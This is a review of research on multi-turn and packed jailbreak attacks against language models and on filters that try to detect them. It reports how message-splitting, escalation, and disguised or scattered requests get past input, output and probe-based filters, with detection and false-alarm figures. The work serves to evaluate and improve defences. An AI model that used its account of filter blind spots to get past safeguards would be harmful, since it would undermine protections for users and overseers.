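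The experiment supports the claim that protection is greater for familiar patterns. This is weaker than the conclusion in the paper's summary, that defence against one pattern does not generalise to others. For example, a defence that cut jailbreak success by 50 points on a familiar pattern and 25 on an unfamiliar one would fit the reported gap and still give useful protection against the unfamiliar pattern.

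Nihal and colleagues also argue that each model has its own profile of vulnerability to the patterns, but some of these profiles look unstable. On 50 especially harmful requests, personal stories worked against Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% of the time and technical teaching 42%. On a broader set of 300 requests, technical teaching was the most successful pattern, at 71.3%. The change may come from the mix of subjects, since the best pattern differed by type of harm, but it could also be chance, since the first set had only 50 requests.

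The best single pattern succeeded 36.7% of the time on Claude 3 Haiku, and trying all five raised this to 75.0%. The team takes this as evidence that the patterns expose different weaknesses, but extra attempts alone could explain the increase, as with the packed layouts. Five independent attempts, each with a 36.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once 90% of the time.

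## Do filters built for one format catch attacks in the other?

Filters built for single messages catch many attacks spread over a conversation, but how many they catch depends heavily on the attack. Each extra message gives a filter another chance to flag something, which helps it catch attacks but also makes it interrupt more harmless conversations. Some of the highest detection rates come from filters that also flag most harmless conversations, or from tests that included no harmless conversations.

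### What a filter can read

Suppose the bookshop adds a filter to stop its chatbot from giving away endings. If the filter checks only the newest message, it is unlikely to block a question about which character the second clue points to. A filter that checks the whole conversation can also take into account the earlier questions about clues and suspects. Another option is to check the chatbot's reply for the murderer's name, but then the filter has to hold back or interrupt the answer.

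Some filters use the model's internal signals, such as its activations. These filters can need very little extra compute because the model already produces the signals, but only someone who runs the model can access them.

### The same coded requests, whole and divided

Gibbs and colleagues tested two filters on the coded requests from their matched comparison: NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, and LLM Judge, which the team built. LLM Judge uses a language model to sort each message into a harmless category or one of four harmful ones. Both filters ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For attacks divided across messages, the filter received either each message alone or each message with the conversation so far.

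The team also sent harmless coded conversations. Some contained ordinary requests, and others contained alarming words but had a harmless purpose, such as preventing abuse. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Filter | Whole attacks missed | Divided attacks missed, message alone | Divided attacks missed, with conversation | Ordinary conversations flagged | Harmless conversations with alarming words flagged |
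|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| LLM Judge, GPT-3.5 | 27.2 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 6.4 | 77.1 |
| LLM Judge, GPT-4 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 35.7 |

On GPT-4, both filters caught every divided attack but missed many of the same attacks sent whole, the opposite of what an attacker would want from dividing a request.

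NeMo's perfect score on GPT-4 means very little, because it also flagged 96.1% of ordinary conversations. Its instructions told it to block garbled language and code, and a harmless request in code can look like both. The scoring rule also made longer conversations more likely to be flagged, because one flagged message counted as a block of the whole conversation. At 12 messages, the length of the team's printed example, a filter with a 24% chance of flagging each harmless message would flag about 96% of harmless conversations.

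LLM Judge's result on GPT-4 is more impressive, since the filter flagged only 2.1% of ordinary conversations. But it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both filters often react to such words without identifying the request. Splitting the attack across messages would make the harmful words easier to detect, because each one then appears almost alone in a short message next to its code word. An attack that never states the harmful words might be flagged much less often.

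On GPT-3.5, giving the filters more context made them miss more attacks. NeMo's miss rate rose from 45.5% to 62.2%, and LLM Judge's from 5.2% to 17.5%. A weaker model may lose track of one suspicious word among many ordinary messages, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The team measured false alarms only on divided conversations. Without the same figures for whole messages, we can't tell how much of the difference between formats comes from better detection and how much from flagging more readily.

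### How false alarms add up

False alarms add up over a conversation, just as an attacker's repeated tries do, so a filter that seems tolerable when tested on single messages could interrupt many harmless conversations. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To keep the rate per conversation at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of messages.

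In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain conversations. A bookshop customer who keeps discussing poisonings might set off the filter repeatedly, while one who asks about cookbooks never does. The share of ten-message conversations with a false alarm would then be between 5% and 40%.

The same arithmetic makes the filter more likely to catch an attack that contains several harmful messages. If it recognises 20% of harmful messages, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one out of ten. Gradual escalation reduces this advantage because many of its messages are ordinary questions.

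### Conversations packed into one message

Ha and colleagues tested the reverse conversion on Llama Guard 3 by packing the 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from their main experiment into single messages. The filter passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, compared with 56.6% of the bulleted lists, 58.5% of the numbered lists and 58.5% of the code-like versions. Packing made the attacks somewhat easier to catch in every layout.

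The paper nevertheless concludes that packed messages are better at getting past filters. Like the 17.5-point gain in the main experiment, that conclusion relies on the best of the three layouts, which passed 71.0% of the time.

The difference between formats is also small compared with the overall failure rate. Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the attacks in each format. Every input was an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter flags harmless messages.

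In *Defensive M2S*, Kim used packing as a defence. He trained three filters on 779 conversations, either in full or with only the user's messages packed into a list or code-like layout. He then tested each trained filter on 2,037 attack conversations from SafeDialBench, in the format used to train it. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught, averaged over three training runs.

| Filter | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like structure |
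|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

The paper emphasises Qwen3Guard's 93.8% detection rate, which it reached while reading 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. But packing lowered the detection rate in eight of the nine combinations. Qwen3Guard's rate was also three times as high with bullets as with numbers, and it seems unlikely that this gap reflects a better ability to recognise attacks. A filter that flags everything would catch 100% of attacks, and the test included no harmless conversations to show whether Qwen3Guard was flagging those too.

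Kim did measure false alarms on a smaller set, but only for Llama Guard 3. Given the packed versions, the filter caught 98.0% of 102 attacks and wrongly flagged one or two of 93 harmless conversations. On SafeDialBench, it caught at most about a quarter of packed attacks, so good results on one collection are weak evidence of good results on another.

Packing also discards the model's replies. As Kim acknowledges, a filter could then miss the moment when the model starts to comply.

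### A single-message detector in a conversation

*GradSafe* is a detector for single messages that uses gradients, which measure how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. It pairs a message with an agreeable opening word and computes the gradient. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the detector compares each new one with an average from known harmful requests:

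score = cos(gradient for this message, average harmful gradient)

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* applied this detector to groups of one to seven consecutive user messages and took the highest score in each conversation. It also scored all the user's messages together. The attacks were the same 537 human-written conversations, and the harmless examples were 2,000 real chats from the WildChat collection, sampled to have similar lengths.

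The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

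On Llama, the detector worked best on human-written attacks when it ignored the surrounding conversation. The paper's explanation is that ordinary messages dilute the signal from a harmful one. On Qwen, more context helped slightly, but the detector was barely better than guessing. Even the best setting caught only 51% of the attacks when the threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless chats.

Crescendo was much harder to detect. Conversation length may partly explain the low results. The 149 successful Crescendo conversations averaged about three user messages, while 63% of the harmless chats had more than three, and longer chats have more chances to produce one high score. But length can't explain the 0.32 in the last column, where each conversation got only one score.

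The choice of harmless examples mattered at least as much as the amount of context. With 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, the three-message version reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 on real chats. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. Blocking that many conversations would make a product useless, though some of the flags may have been correct, since some real chats contained jailbreak templates or role-play.

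*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar problem with filters that read full conversations. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC of about 1 on artificial test conversations. On human-written ones, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 (a small version with one billion parameters) fell to 0.695, so access to the whole conversation was not enough by itself for reliable detection.

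### Average or maximum?

A detector that scores each part of a conversation has to combine the scores. Averaging them can hide one harmful passage among many harmless ones, but taking the highest score can flag a whole conversation because one harmless passage looks harmful.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to act as filters. Their training data included conversations, but they set each probe's threshold using only short prompts. The table shows four of their 16 detectors, with all figures in percent. The harmless examples were security questions that resemble attacks.

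| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 8.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| The team's selected probe | 8.6 | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Simple probe, average score | 13.7 | 63.3 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Simple probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 75.4 |

The average missed nearly two thirds of the multi-turn attacks. The highest moving average missed very few but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. The selected probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, was a compromise between the two.

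Of the 16 detectors, 14 missed a larger share of multi-turn attacks than of short ones. The other two each flagged more than 70% of harmless conversations. This is good evidence that attacks are harder to detect in conversations, at least when thresholds are set on short prompts. However, the attacks differed in more than format, because experts wrote or selected the short ones and a model generated the conversations. The false-alarm rates for conversations are also rough, because they all appear to come from a sample of 61.

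The team reports that its methods do not fully solve multi-turn attacks. Google has still deployed such probes with Gemini, partly because they cost so little to run. The selected probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model filter. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

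### Single-message defences applied at every turn

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether single-message protection works in conversations. In *THRD*, they applied two existing single-message defences, PROACT and SAGE, separately at every turn and compared them with their own defence, THRD, which also considers the conversation history.

THRD first rates the newest message from 1 to 5 for risk. Separate checks then judge whether the conversation is heading towards harm and whether the model's last reply might have helped. It combines them as

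total risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where R is the rating for the newest message and H combines the warnings from the previous turn. Past warnings count fully when the new message looks harmless (R = 1), count half when R = 3, and add nothing when R = 5. If the total rises over several turns, THRD adds a further penalty. Above 3.5 it refuses, and it then refuses everything else in that conversation.

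The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests from HarmBench. AutoDAN is a single-turn attack, while Tempest and X-Teaming are multi-turn. Tempest explores several continuations of a conversation at once. The last column uses harmless single messages from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | AutoDAN success | Tempest success | X-Teaming success | Harmless messages refused |
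|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| PROACT | 0.0 | 2.6 | 63.5 | 19.7 |
| SAGE | 0.0 | 4.9 | 86.2 | 61.2 |
| THRD | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 12.4 |

The single-message defences stopped AutoDAN completely. Against the conversational attacks, they nearly always stopped Tempest but usually failed to stop X-Teaming. On Llama 3 8B, SAGE did much better against X-Teaming, limiting the attack's success rate to 17.5%, but it refused 99.6% of the harmless messages.

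Ma and colleagues also removed parts of THRD to see which ones mattered. Against X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B, 1.6% of attacks succeeded with the full version, 26.1% without the check on the history, and 33.3% without the checks on both the history and the replies. This is much better evidence for reading the conversation than a comparison between different defences, because the rest of the system stayed the same. Removing the rule of refusing everything after one refusal had a smaller effect, with 5.2% of attacks succeeding.

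They also point out that THRD caught only 18% to 29% of X-Teaming attacks on the first turn. This shows that a filter has to keep checking after the opening message, but not that it has to read the history, because a filter that reads only the newest message can also catch an attack on turn two if that message is suspicious enough. The order of the earlier messages seems to matter little, since shuffling them raised Tempest's success rate by 0.6 points or less.

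THRD slows each turn by about 15 seconds on Qwen and 22 on Llama with one consumer graphics card, mostly because it analyses the conversation history. The team measured its 12.4% false-alarm rate only on single messages, after trying several prompts and keeping the best. In a conversation, one false alarm would make the chatbot refuse every later message, however harmless.

### Warning the model instead of blocking the user

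A filter can also pass its warnings on to the model. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini, starting from 466 risky medical questions from patients, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound. A second model then wrote three follow-up messages pressing for an answer, for example by claiming an emergency or medical training.

Their classifier used the conversation so far to assign the newest message to one of five types of medical harm or to a harmless category. If it flagged the message as harmful, it added a warning before GPT-4.1-mini received the message. The table shows the results in percent.

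| Turn | Unsafe replies without warnings | Unsafe replies with warnings | Correct type of harm | Harmful messages taken for harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 | 17.2 | 95.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 77.7 | 46.1 | 62.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 29.0 | 52.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 26.6 | 48.5 | 1.5 |

The classifier got much worse at identifying the type of harm but still detected that something was wrong. This was enough to cut unsafe replies on the last turn by about two thirds. The classifier missed few messages, so most of the remaining unsafe replies probably came from GPT-4.1-mini replying unsafely despite the warning.

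The weakness is again false alarms. The classifier, which also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 45 of 100 harmless single messages from XSTest. A version running on Claude Sonnet flagged 16. XSTest messages are deliberately tricky, so ordinary patients would probably trigger fewer warnings. Still, Sheoran and Hao consider a 45% false-alarm rate unacceptable for clinical use.

A classifier this ready to suspect harm will miss few harmful messages. One could test how much its judgement contributed by adding a general warning to every message and checking whether unsafe replies fall by as much. A mistaken warning may do less damage than a mistaken block because the model can still answer, but the study did not measure how warnings affected harmless conversations.

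### Filters that read the whole exchange

Of the model developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed results on this question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a system with one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. The system raised refusals on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through long, harmless text, such as computer code, and had the model put it together. Others had the model answer in metaphors or substitute words that looked innocent to a filter that couldn't see the question. As with jigsaw attacks, the disguise made the task harder for the model. Two such attacks lowered Claude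 Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other.

The team replaced the two filters with one that checks the user's input and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, with the conversation as context. They later reduced the compute this needed by screening every exchange with a small classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to a larger one. In the final version, a probe on the model's activations does the initial screening.

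Paid testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts attacks that drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
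| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found less than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt against the filter for the whole exchange as against the separate filters. But they found only two against it, so this is weak evidence. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems combined had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a difference that large from the separate filters less than 5% of the time. The newer systems also differed in other ways, including the models they protected and, for some, the questions and payments to testers.

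The results support reading questions and answers together, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate success rates for single messages and conversations, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from earlier turns. The protection also covers only a narrow set of subjects. With substantial effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the paid programme found jailbreaks that worked across all the questions on the third system in the table.

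The low refusal rates are still encouraging. At 0.05% per query, about 0.5% of conversations with ten independent queries would include a refusal, compared with 40% in the earlier example. But real traffic contains few questions about weapons, so it might be much harder to keep refusals this low with a filter that covers a broader range of harms.

The computation required need not rule out monitoring whole conversations either. A filter that rereads everything after each of ten equally long turns processes 55 turns' worth of text instead of 10, but it can avoid much of the extra work by storing earlier calculations. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler describe a detector that condenses each turn into a summary and looks back at the details only when needed.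 On 14,038 conversations, it had half the false-alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative they tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, was also higher, at 0.94 compared with about 0.87.
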